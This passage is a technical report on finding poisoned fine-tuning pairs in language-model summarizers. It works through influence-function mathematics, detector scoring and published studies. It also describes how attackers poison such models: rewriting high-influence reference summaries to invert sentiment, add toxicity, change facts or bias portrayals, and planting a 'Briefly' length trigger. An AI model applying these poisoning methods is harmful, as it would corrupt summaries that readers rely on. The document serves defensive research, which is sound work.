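# Finding poisoned fine-tuning examples in language model summarizers after training

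## How summarizers are poisoned and what a detector must find

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters or adds training examples so that a model trained on them behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Text summarizers are vulnerable because developers often build them by further training a general language model on a few thousand examples, which may come from a public dataset that nobody has checked line by line. Post-hoc detection means searching for the poisoned examples after that training, using the trained model as a source of evidence.

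Much of the direct evidence on summarizers comes from Thota and Nilizadeh, two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Arlington. They built a poisoning attack in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024). They then built a defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) and tested it on that attack and two new ones.

### Fine-tuning a summarizer and scoring its output

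Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general model into a summarizer. Each example is a document-summary pair: a source document and a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. For every word of the reference summary the model computes a probability, given the document and the words so far, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to push those probabilities up. For a document $D$ and a reference summary with words $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the quantity that training drives down, the loss, is

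$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, D),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the summary is true of the document. An altered summary moves the parameters by the same rule as an honest one, and in a set of only a few thousand pairs each pair carries a good deal of weight.

Most of these models are designed to write abstractive summaries, which condense a text in new sentences. An extractive summarizer instead copies sentences from the source. Poisoning seems to push models from abstractive towards extractive summaries.

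Developers usually check a summarizer with ROUGE, which scores the overlap between a generated summary and a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan to close the library." A summary with "approved" in place of "rejected" shares eight of its nine words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.89 out of 1. "Councillors voted to keep the library open" is correct but shares only three words, so it gets 0.38.

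So a summary with a flipped meaning can pass a ROUGE check in principle, but it is less clear how often this happens in practice. Thota and Nilizadeh state in their 2026 paper that poisoned models keep their ROUGE scores, but their published figures measure the small drop caused by their repair step, not the gap between clean and poisoned models. Their 2024 paper has no ROUGE scores for poisoned models either. The claim is plausible for a one-word edit, but less so for a model that has begun to copy whole sentences.

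### Poison with and without a trigger

In a trigger-based attack, the model summarizes normally unless the input contains a trigger, which is a word or pattern that switches on the planted behaviour. Trigger-free poison acts on ordinary inputs, so any user may receive a bad summary, and a defender has no special phrase to search for.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe poison with and without a trigger using the same two functions. A trigger function changes the input, and a label-changing function changes the answer paired with it. In trigger-free poison, the trigger function leaves the input unchanged, which they call an identity trigger. They also separate clean-label poison, where a human reader would still accept the answer as correct, from dirty-label poison, where the answer no longer fits. A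 summarization pair has no label in the strict sense, but the reference summary fills the same role. Their "poison rate" is what this report calls the poison share, the percentage of the fine-tuning set that is poisoned.

Early attacks on summarizers used triggers. Fendley and colleagues review one by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who trained models to put a chosen "spin" on a summary, such as an insult, whenever the trigger was present. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a much newer attack, which poisons 2% of the training examples that ask for a brief summary. The attacker rewords the request and replaces the short reference summary with the long one. One of the triggers is the word "Briefly". After fine-tuning, that word and many of its synonyms produce a summary several times longer than the user wanted, so honest users set off the attack by accident.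 The attacker wants the long summary to stay fluent and faithful. Because only the length is wrong, a check for hostile tone or false statements would miss such a pair.

A trigger as common as "briefly" also blurs the line between triggered and trigger-free attacks. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by whether a condition on the input controls the bad behaviour, and they allow that one attack can both plant a conditional response and shift the model's general behaviour. Their trigger-free category mostly concerns models that stop refusing harmful requests or start refusing harmless ones. Thota and Nilizadeh study a different problem, summarizers that quietly misreport their sources.

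### The 2024 attack

Thota and Nilizadeh attacked three pre-trained models, BART, T5 and Pegasus, which each take in one text and generate another. They drew 2,000 training pairs at random from each of two datasets. MultiNews pairs clusters of news articles with summaries that people wrote for newser.com, and Multi-XScience does something similar with abstracts of scientific papers.

The attacker first fine-tunes a public model on the clean document-summary pairs, then ranks those pairs by influence score, which estimates how much the model's loss on chosen outputs would change if that pair had more weight in training. The attacker then rewrites the summaries of the most influential pairs, leaves the documents unchanged, and fine-tunes on the mix of clean and poisoned pairs. Thota and Nilizadeh rewrote between 50 and 1,000 of the 2,000 summaries (2.5% to 50%) and measured the outcome on 2,000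 test documents.

They had two objectives, sentiment inversion and toxic injection. For the first, they asked GPT-3.5 to reverse the sentiment of each summary and otherwise keep its sentences intact. For the second, they asked GPT-2, an older model without the safeguards of its successors, to add toxic content. One MultiNews summary about American jobs figures shows both. In the original, unemployment drops to 8.2% and a newspaper blog calls the jobs total a bad number. In the inverted version, unemployment increases to 8.2% and the number is good. The toxic version keeps the first two sentences of the original and replaces the rest with one that blames lazy minorities and women. The inverted version changes a fact as well as the sentiment, so sentiment inversion already overlapped with making false statements.

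Thota and Nilizadeh counted inversions by matching each sentence of a generated summary with its counterpart in the document and comparing the two with a sentiment classifier. Inverted training summaries caused slight changes at a poison share of 5% and strongly skewed all three models at 30%. Toxic training summaries had visible effects only from about 15%. From that share on, the generated summaries averaged between 0.5 and 0.7 for toxicity on Google's Perspective API, which rates text from 0 to 1. The poisoned training summaries averaged 0.68. Surprisingly, a model with 15% toxic training data came close to that level, but the paper does not specify whether the generated summaries' average covers all of them or only some.

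The exact percentages come mainly from a transfer test, in which Thota and Nilizadeh used one model to pick the influential pairs and trained another on the poisoned set. The table shows some of these percentages, rounded to whole numbers. Each entry is the percentage of test summaries with inverted sentiment, even in the row for toxic poison.

| Poison and dataset | Pairs chosen with | Model trained | 10% poisoned | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
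|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted, MultiNews | BART | T5 | 23 | 80 | 89 | 91 | 94 |
| Inverted, MultiNews | BART | Pegasus | 19 | 64 | 83 | 87 | 88 |
| Inverted, MultiNews | T5 | BART | 59 | 71 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Inverted, Multi-XScience | BART | T5 | 9 | 58 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| Toxic, MultiNews | BART | T5 | 5 | 8 | 38 | 69 | 78 |

Inverted summaries usually increase most steeply as the share of altered pairs goes from 10% to 20%, or from 200 to 400 pairs in this set-up. Below 10%, the damage depends heavily on the dataset and on the model used to choose the pairs. In the transfer tests on MultiNews, T5 did worse than Pegasus or BART when each was trained on the same chosen pairs, which does not fit well with the paper's conclusion that T5 resists sentiment inversion better than the other two models.

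Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the results. Thota and Nilizadeh used the test sets of the two datasets to compute influence and also measured damage on test documents, but a real attacker would seldom have access to such data. They also did not compare their choice of pairs with a random one, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from high influence and how much from the number of altered summaries. Because the chosen pairs ranked high on influence before they were altered, a detector that ranks training pairs by influence may catch this attack more easily than an attack that chooses pairs without regard to influence.

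Poisoning also shifted the models toward copying from the source, starting at a poison share of 7.5% for BART-Large and 10% for T5 and Pegasus. Thota and Nilizadeh measured this by matching each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the document and averaging the similarities, so a higher score means closer copying. They repeated the measurement in 2026 on nine models with 10% poison. Clean models scored between 0.59 and 0.71, and poisoned ones between 0.77 and 0.90.

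The cause of the rise in copying is unknown, and the 2024 paper leaves it to later work. The measure may explain part of the rise, because a sentence copied from the document with a "not" added would still look very similar to its source. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the paper also includes a summary that a poisoned model assembled from nearly unchanged source sentences. A rise in copying can warn a defender that something has happened to the model, but it does not identify which training pairs are responsible.

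### Factual distortion and representational bias

Sentiment inversion can be crude. After fine-tuning on MultiNews with 10% inverted pairs, one model summarized a report of a London book theft by negating nearly every statement in it. The summary said that thieves "have not stolen" the books and that a dealer "does not tell Sky News" about the loss. Anyone who reads that summary will suspect a fault, and it contains ample signal for a sentiment classifier.

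The two objectives that Thota and Nilizadeh added in 2026 are harder to spot. Factual distortion changes a single fact in the reference summary, preferably a name, organization, place or date, and otherwise an important number. Representational bias changes how a summary portrays a demographic group, for instance by swapping a pronoun, moving a role from a woman to a man or altering a word about someone's competence. If the summary mentions no group, the attacker adds a short phrase that mentions one. For both objectives, the researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, write the altered summaries. They told it to keep the grammar fluent and the length and wording close to the original.

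A poisoned summary may differ from the original by only one word. In an invented example, a news article has this reference summary: "Maria Ortega, chief executive of Riverside Hospital, hired 40 nurses in March after cutting spending on agency staff." A factual distortion changes "March" to "May", which contradicts the article, so a careful comparison of the two texts can find it. A biased version calls her "the emotional chief executive", which may not contradict the article at all. In a single summary this looks like an odd choice of adjective, and it becomes recognizable as poison only when summaries across many pairs repeatedly use such adjectives for women in charge.

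The four objectives therefore need different content checks (tests of the pair's own text): a sentiment comparison, a toxicity classifier, a test of factual consistency with the source, and a count of how the summary describes different groups. None of these checks covers a fifth objective, such as excessive length.

### What the defender holds

The searches a defender can run depend on what the defender has. In the most favourable case, which Thota and Nilizadeh call white-box, the defender has the fine-tuning pairs, the model's parameters and the details of the training procedure. The defender can then compute an influence score for each pair and read the suspicious ones, but does not know which pairs are poisoned, or whether any are.

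Computing an influence score also requires a query set, the outputs against which influence is measured. The query set can consist of clean validation summaries. For a defender who trusts none of the data, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest treating pairs with low influence as probably clean and building the validation set from those. This works only to the extent that poisoned pairs have high influence, and the detector already relies on this assumption.

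A reported bad output helps the defender narrow the search for poisoned examples. If a reader complains that a summary gave a false date, a defender who still has the data and the model can search for training pairs that made that error more likely, rather than pairs that seem unusual in general. However, this search starts after some harm has occurred, and it may miss poison with a different purpose.

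A defender who downloads a fine-tuned summarizer without its training data has no training pairs to examine. They can feed it documents and study the summaries, but at best they can judge only the model as a whole. Thota and Nilizadeh call this setting black-box, although their defender has the model's file and can run it locally. Li and colleagues use the term more strictly, for a defender who sees only the final text, and they define other levels with more access, such as to the probabilities of the output words.

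Li and colleagues also list the extra material that defenders tend to rely on, including small sets of ordinary examples for checking the model and small sets of known harmful examples. They warn that such defences can fail or make matters worse when the defender's idea of harmful behaviour does not match the attacker's goal. This applies to summarizers as well, since a collection of toxic summaries is little help in detecting an attack that changes dates.

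### Scoring a detector

Researchers test a detector by poisoning some fine-tuning pairs themselves, so they know which are bad, and counting the pairs it flags. In a hypothetical example, a fine-tuning set has 2,000 pairs, 100 of them poisoned, and the detector flags 150.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 70 | 1,830 | 1,900 |
| Total | 150 | 1,850 | 2,000 |

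Precision, the fraction of flagged examples that are poisoned, is 80 of 150, or 53%. Recall, the fraction of poisoned examples that the detector flags, is 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate, the fraction of clean examples that the detector flags, is 70 of 1,900, or 3.7%. Accuracy is of little use here because a detector that flags nothing would be correct on 95% of the examples.

Nearly half the flags are wrong, even with a false positive rate of only 3.7%, because clean pairs far outnumber poisoned ones. Precision falls further as poison gets rarer. With the same recall and false positive rate but only 20 poisoned pairs in the 2,000, the detector would flag 16 of them along with about 73 clean ones, and precision would be 18%. With 200 poisoned pairs, it would be about 71%. Precision measured in an experiment with 10% poison is therefore a poor guide to precision on a dataset in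 which an attacker has poisoned 1%, unless the false positive rate is also reported.

Many detectors rank pairs from most to least suspicious instead of flagging them outright, so someone has to choose a cutoff. A strict cutoff tends to give high precision and low recall, and a loose one the reverse. Plotting precision against recall at every cutoff produces a curve, and the area under it, or auPR, summarizes the whole ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of pairs that are poisoned, which is 0.05 in the example. An auPR of 0.4 would be eight times better than chance there, but worse than chance in a set where half the pairs were poisoned.

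## Why a poisoned example might stand out mathematically

To rank document-summary pairs by suspicion, a detector needs a score that tends to be higher for poisoned pairs. Thota and Nilizadeh use the influence score. They argue that a poisoned pair teaches the model an artificial link, such as one between a positive document and a negative summary, and that learning this link requires unusually large changes to the model's parameters. This argument mostly holds in a very simple model, where it can be checked exactly. In a language model, the score relies on several approximations, and experiments have given conflicting results about how well they work.

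### Deriving the influence score

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd data points can shift an estimate. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to machine learning to estimate how a prediction would change without a particular training example. Retraining the model without that example would measure this directly, but testing 2,000 pairs this way would take 2,000 training runs. Koh and Liang instead calculated how the prediction changes when the weight of one example changes very slightly.

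Suppose training on examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i, \theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let $\theta_\varepsilon$ be the parameters that minimize $R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z, \theta)$. At a minimum the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, is zero:

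$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives the rate at which the parameters move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

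Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how steeply the average loss curves in each direction. The chain rule then turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on a query $q$:

$$I(z, q) = -\nabla \ell(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

The score is positive if extra weight on $z$ raises the loss on $q$ and negative if it lowers the loss. Removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated change in the query's loss is $-I(z,q)/n$. For a set of queries, the defender averages the scores.

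The training gradient $\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$ gives the direction and strength of $z$'s pull on the parameters. It is large when the model fits $z$ badly. The query gradient $\nabla \ell(q, \hat\theta)$ shows which parameters most affect the loss on $q$. The inverse Hessian measures what Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of all the other training examples. $z$ cannot shift the parameters far in a direction that would sharply raise the loss on those examples, but it can shift them much further in a direction that barely changes that loss.

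Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and its predictions closely matched the results of retraining. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the query appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

### Fitting a mean to poisoned data

The smallest useful example has a single parameter, a mean $\mu$ fitted to a list of numbers. Every clean value is $+1$, every poisoned value is $-1$, and $p$ is the poison share. Take half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2$, as the loss. The fitted mean is then $\mu = 1 - 2p$, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for a value $y$ is $\mu - y$, which comes to $-2p$ for a clean value and $2(1-p)$ for a poisoned one. For a clean query of $+1$, the influence formula gives

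$$I_{\text{clean}} = -4p^2, \qquad I_{\text{poisoned}} = 4p(1-p), \qquad \frac{|I_{\text{poisoned}}|}{|I_{\text{clean}}|} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Poison share | Fitted mean | Influence of a clean point | Influence of a poisoned point | Ratio of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.0004 | 0.0396 | 99 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

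At a poison share of 10%, the mean lies close to the clean values, so a poisoned point influences it much more than a clean point does. More poison moves the mean towards $-1$, closer to the poisoned points and further from the clean ones. The absolute influence of a poisoned point keeps rising up to a share of 50%, but the influence of a clean point rises faster, and a ranking depends on the contrast between them. Past 50%, the clean points stand out instead.

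At exactly 50% poison, the influences of clean and poisoned points differ only in sign. A ranking by signed influence would still put every poisoned point ahead of every clean one, but a ranking by absolute value could not separate them. Thota and Nilizadeh rank by absolute value and test poison shares up to 50%. Ranking by absolute value helps when the defender is unsure whether the query is clean or poisoned. If the query is a poisoned value of $-1$ instead of $+1$, every sign reverses, but the ratio of absolute values stays the same.

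A query set that mixes clean and poisoned examples causes a more serious problem. At the minimum, the gradient averaged over the training set is zero. A query set with the same share of poison also has an average gradient of zero, so every training example gets an influence of zero. At 10% poison, for instance, nine clean queries contribute $-0.2$ each and one poisoned query contributes $+1.8$, which cancel out. A random sample of the untrusted data is therefore a poor query set, however large it is. The defender needs queries that are cleaner than the training data, or a collection of known bad outputs.

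Honest but unusual values of $-1$ would also have nine times the influence of an ordinary point if they made up 10% of the data. Similarly, in a summarizer, a correct summary of a court ruling may rank high because nearly all the other documents are sports reports. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) refers to earlier work in which outliers with very large gradients received exaggerated influence scores. A high rank is a reason to read the pair, but only weak evidence of an attack.

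The example also leaves out memorization. A single mean cannot fit both $+1$ and $-1$, so rare poisoned points always keep a large gradient. But a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters may fit both the clean and the poisoned pairs. If it memorizes a poisoned summary, the gradient for that pair shrinks towards zero, and the influence score tends to shrink with it.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

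The Hessian of a model with $d$ parameters has $d^2$ entries. For a summarizer with 400 million parameters, that is $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ numbers, or about 640 petabytes at four bytes each. The work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of $d$. When the model has far more parameters than training examples, the matrix may not have an inverse. Researchers usually add a small positive number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry, a step called damping, to make sure an inverse exists. They still need a way to compute the inverse that takes less memory and computation.

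**TracIn.** Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following the training run itself. When training takes a step of size $\eta_t$ on example $z$, the parameters change by $-\eta_t \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$. The loss on a query $q$ then falls by approximately $\eta_t \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(q, \theta_t)$. Adding up these reductions for every step would require replaying the whole run, so in practice TracIn uses $k$ saved copies of the model, or checkpoints:

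$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla \ell(q, \theta_{t_i}).$$

The sign runs the other way here, so a positive score means that $z$ helped reduce the loss on $q$.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of such methods, calls unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues extend the derivation to batches of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that using only some checkpoints can also make the estimates less accurate. In a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found that estimates from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than estimates from the final one, because gradients are small late in training. A defender who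 kept only the finished summarizer has only its final checkpoint.

TracIn can also work without a query set, by measuring each example's influence on its own loss. In the mean-fitting example, this squares the contrast, so a poisoned point scores 81 times as high as a clean one at 10% poison, but the two score the same at 50%. Pruthi and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 10% of its training labels changed to plausible wrong ones. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions, but more than half of the images in that top fifth may have had correct labels.

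**DataInf.** Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, keep the Hessian but replace it with a form that is easy to invert. They approximate it for each layer by the average of the products $g_i g_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$, and add damping. The exact calculation would then require the inverse of an average. DataInf uses the average of the inverses:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

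The Sherman-Morrison formula gives each inverse on the right directly:

$$\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + g_i^\top g_i}\Big).$$

The influence score now needs only dot products between gradients, and the computer never has to build or store the large matrix.

Swapping the two operations introduces an error. For the numbers 1 and 3, the inverse of the average is 0.5, while the average of the inverses is about 0.67. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the approximated matrix that grows with the square of the number of trainable parameters in a layer. They therefore recommend DataInf for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. Fine-tuning all of a summarizer's parameters would mean training many more parameters per layer, and the bound would then be too loose to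 guarantee a small error.

Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with the exact damped score on RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that they trained with LoRA to classify text. On one dataset, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores, compared with 0.50 for plain gradient products. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the LoRA matrices grew. On another dataset, DataInf scored 4,500 examples in 13 seconds, while the exact method took more than three hours.

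The DataInf paper also reports an experiment that flipped 20% of the labels and ranked the examples by influence. DataInf found the wrong labels about as well as the exact score did, and sometimes better. The paper suggests this may be because exact influence does not specifically measure whether a label is wrong, since a correctly labelled but ambiguous example can also have a large influence.

**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates each layer's part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the approximation, and a further pass over the training data corrects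 its scale in each main direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Kwon and colleagues caution that it is not straightforward to apply to models trained with LoRA.

### Where the theory strains

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Language models rarely satisfy either condition. Damping makes the formula computable but changes what it estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, influence functions approximate the "proximal Bregman response" rather than the result of retraining without an example. This response is roughly how the model would change if training gave one example more weight but penalized changes to the model's other predictions.

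*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) explains that the response is large when the model can fit an example only by departing from predictions it otherwise makes consistently. This may help a defender, because a summary that negates its source should conflict with what the model learns from the clean pairs. Adding "emotional" before "chief executive" creates much less conflict, so there is less reason to expect a high score.

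Influence scores also describe one example at a time, so adding them up can misjudge the effect of a group of poisoned examples. If the mean-fitting example has 2,000 values and 200 are poisoned, the loss on the clean query is 0.02. The formula correctly predicts that removing one poisoned value lowers the loss by about 0.00018. Adding up that prediction for all 200 gives a drop of 0.036, more than the entire loss. Pruthi and colleagues describe an error in the other direction when a dataset contains near-copies. Deleting one copy may change almost nothing, even though the copies together have a strong effect. An attacker who makes the same alteration in hundreds of summaries could create this kind of redundancy.

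Even exact retraining may give an unstable answer. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) cites evidence that the effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to random differences between training runs. A defender could average over several runs, but that would require the heavy computation that influence scores were supposed to avoid.

### Do influence functions work on language models?

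Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, on 20 harmful examples mixed with a varying number of harmless ones. They then used harmful answers from the fine-tuned models as queries and checked whether the highest-ranked training examples were harmful.

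They compared influence methods with representation similarity, which matches a query to training examples by comparing the model's internal activations. In the table, "top one" is how often the highest-ranked example was harmful, and "top 20" is the percentage of the 20 harmful examples ranked in the first 20. A random ranking would score about 50%, 25% and 8% on either measure as the share of harmful examples falls.

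| Model and method | Top one, 50% harmful | 25% | 8% | Top 20, 50% harmful | 25% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 58.8 | 24.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2, similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Mistral, DataInf | 92.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 42.5 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, similarity | 100 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 47.9 | 16.1 |

DataInf's top-20 results are close to chance throughout. Similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but with Mistral at the lowest share of harmful examples, it also missed most of the rest.

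Influence performed worse as the harmful examples became rarer, whereas in the mean-fitting example rare poison is the easiest to find. Part of the decline is due to the falling chance level. Another likely reason is that the model does not have to fit harmful and harmless requests with a single parameter. It can learn to answer both, so harmful examples do not necessarily have large gradients when they are rare.

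Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to damping, which they argue makes the inverse Hessian almost proportional to the identity matrix, so that methods such as DataInf do little more than compare gradients. This follows only if the damping is large relative to the Hessian, because damping has little effect in directions where the Hessian is much larger. Kwon and colleagues also found that DataInf performed much better than plain gradient products in practice. On maths problems with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it retrieved 99.9% of the training examples of the same type as the query, compared with 26% for gradient products.

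Their second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the influence methods' accuracy did fluctuate between checkpoints. The third is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning made Llama 2 comply with about 91% of harmful requests, up from almost none, yet it moved the parameters no further than harmless fine-tuning did. But an influence score depends on the direction in which the parameters move as well as the distance, because it uses the query gradient, and two movements of equal length can have very different effects on a query.

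The two groups' results differ even on similar data. For sentence transformations, such as reversing the order of the words, Kwon and colleagues report that DataInf retrieved 99.7% of the matching training examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues report 24% for Llama 2 on a dataset from that work. Li, Zhao and colleagues used a smaller model and also seem to have treated the sign of the scores differently. Kwon and colleagues looked for examples with the most negative scores, meaning those that most reduce the query's loss, while Li, Zhao and colleagues describe a larger absolute value as more influential. It is unclear whether that explains the gap.

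Later work has answered some of these doubts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They selected queries that a model got right only if it had seen those sentences, and checked whether influence methods ranked the sentences highly. K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction) did best on all four grammatical patterns. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, which suggests the Hessian does contribute useful information.

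The quality of the rankings varied widely. For the largest model trained on general text, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern when it was a "there are few" construction, but at most 30% did when it was a reflexive such as "himself". For facts, the best result was 35%. A simple search for shared words found the reflexives perfectly. These percentages come from a contrastive ranking, which subtracts a sentence's influence on a wrong version of the query. The subtraction was essential for two of the four patterns.

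Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled all gradients to the same length to keep outliers from dominating. This gave very short texts too much weight, and 22% of the top results for facts in one model were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In the mean-fitting example, the same scaling would give every point a score of $+1$ or $-1$, removing the ninefold contrast.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues in which K-FAC and EK-FAC had a lower approximation error than plain gradient comparison. Another 2025 study, by Jaburi and colleagues, found that plain gradient comparison often matched EK-FAC in fine-tuned models. The case for better Hessian approximations is therefore stronger than it was in 2024, but it is not settled for fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues also did not plant poison in their models.

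### Watching influence collapse

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tested this on image classifiers with planted poison. They used three attacks on two sets of 50,000 training images, poisoning between 0.25% and 1% of the data. The defender starts with one test image that the poisoned model misclassifies and tries to trace the error back to the training images responsible. EK-FAC did not do this reliably. When it found nearly all the poison, it also flagged thousands of clean images, and in one setting it found only 17% of the poison.

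Δ-Influence looks for poisoned images by changing the query and measuring how the influence scores change. It gives the misclassified image a random different label, applies a common alteration such as blurring or rotation, and recomputes every training image's influence with EK-FAC. It repeats this for several alterations. The scores of poisoned images tend to drop sharply each time, because the new query no longer contains the link that they taught the model. Li, Li and colleagues call this influence collapse. The scores of clean images change less and in no consistent direction, so the method flags an image only if its score drops past a threshold under nearly all the alterations.

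The mean-fitting example shows the same pattern. Each point's score measures how much it helps to reduce the loss on a query. With 10% of the points poisoned and a bad output of $-1$ as the query, a poisoned point scores 3.24 and a clean one scores $-0.36$. When the query changes to $+1$, the poisoned point's score falls by 3.6 to $-0.36$, while the clean point's rises by only 0.4 to 0.04.

| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall | Δ-Influence precision | Δ-Influence recall |
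|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern over the image | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels kept | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, patch in the corner | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern over the image | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, correct labels kept | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100, patch in the corner | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |

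Precision improved in every case but remained low. EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 images to find all 500 poisoned images in the first row, and Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800. Li, Li and colleagues then retrained the models without the flagged images and counted an attack as removed if it succeeded less than 5% of the time. Δ-Influence removed the attack in all six settings and EK-FAC in three.

Recall can be a misleading measure of success. In the CIFAR-10 attack that keeps correct labels, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 81% instead left the attack fully effective. This fits Thota and Nilizadeh's claim that effective poison has high influence, and implies that many poisoned examples may have little effect. However, the flagged set also contained nearly 3,000 clean images, and removing those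 may also have helped stop the attack.

The choice of query also mattered. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced the misclassified test image with a known poisoned training image, the defence no longer stopped the same attack on CIFAR-10 but still did on CIFAR-100. On a third image dataset, with 10% poison and a corner patch, using ten misclassified images instead of one raised the precision of Δ-Influence from 49% to 67%.

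Summaries do not have a label that a defender can swap at random. The closest equivalent would be to replace a bad summary with a corrected one and compare the scores. Rewording the document might replace blurring an image. Image alterations mattered in the original method because changing only the label produced many more false alarms. A defender of a summarizer would have to find rewordings that also reduce false alarms without changing the facts the summary should report.

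## Planted poison in summarizers: influence ranking followed by content checks

Thota and Nilizadeh reduce false alarms by examining the text of suspicious pairs. Their 2026 detector ranks every document-summary pair by influence score, runs four content checks on the top fifth, and flags each pair that fails at least one check. In tests on nine summarizers with planted poison, 86% to 96% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. At the same poison share, the best precision for Δ-Influence on images was 67%. The paper reports recall of 84% to 94%, but these figures conflict with its other results, and the detector probably found about 70% of the poison.

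### Ranking the pairs

The defender first fine-tunes the base model on all the suspect data, because the influence scores have to come from a model that has learned whatever the attacker planted. A defender who has already fine-tuned a summarizer on this data can use that model instead.

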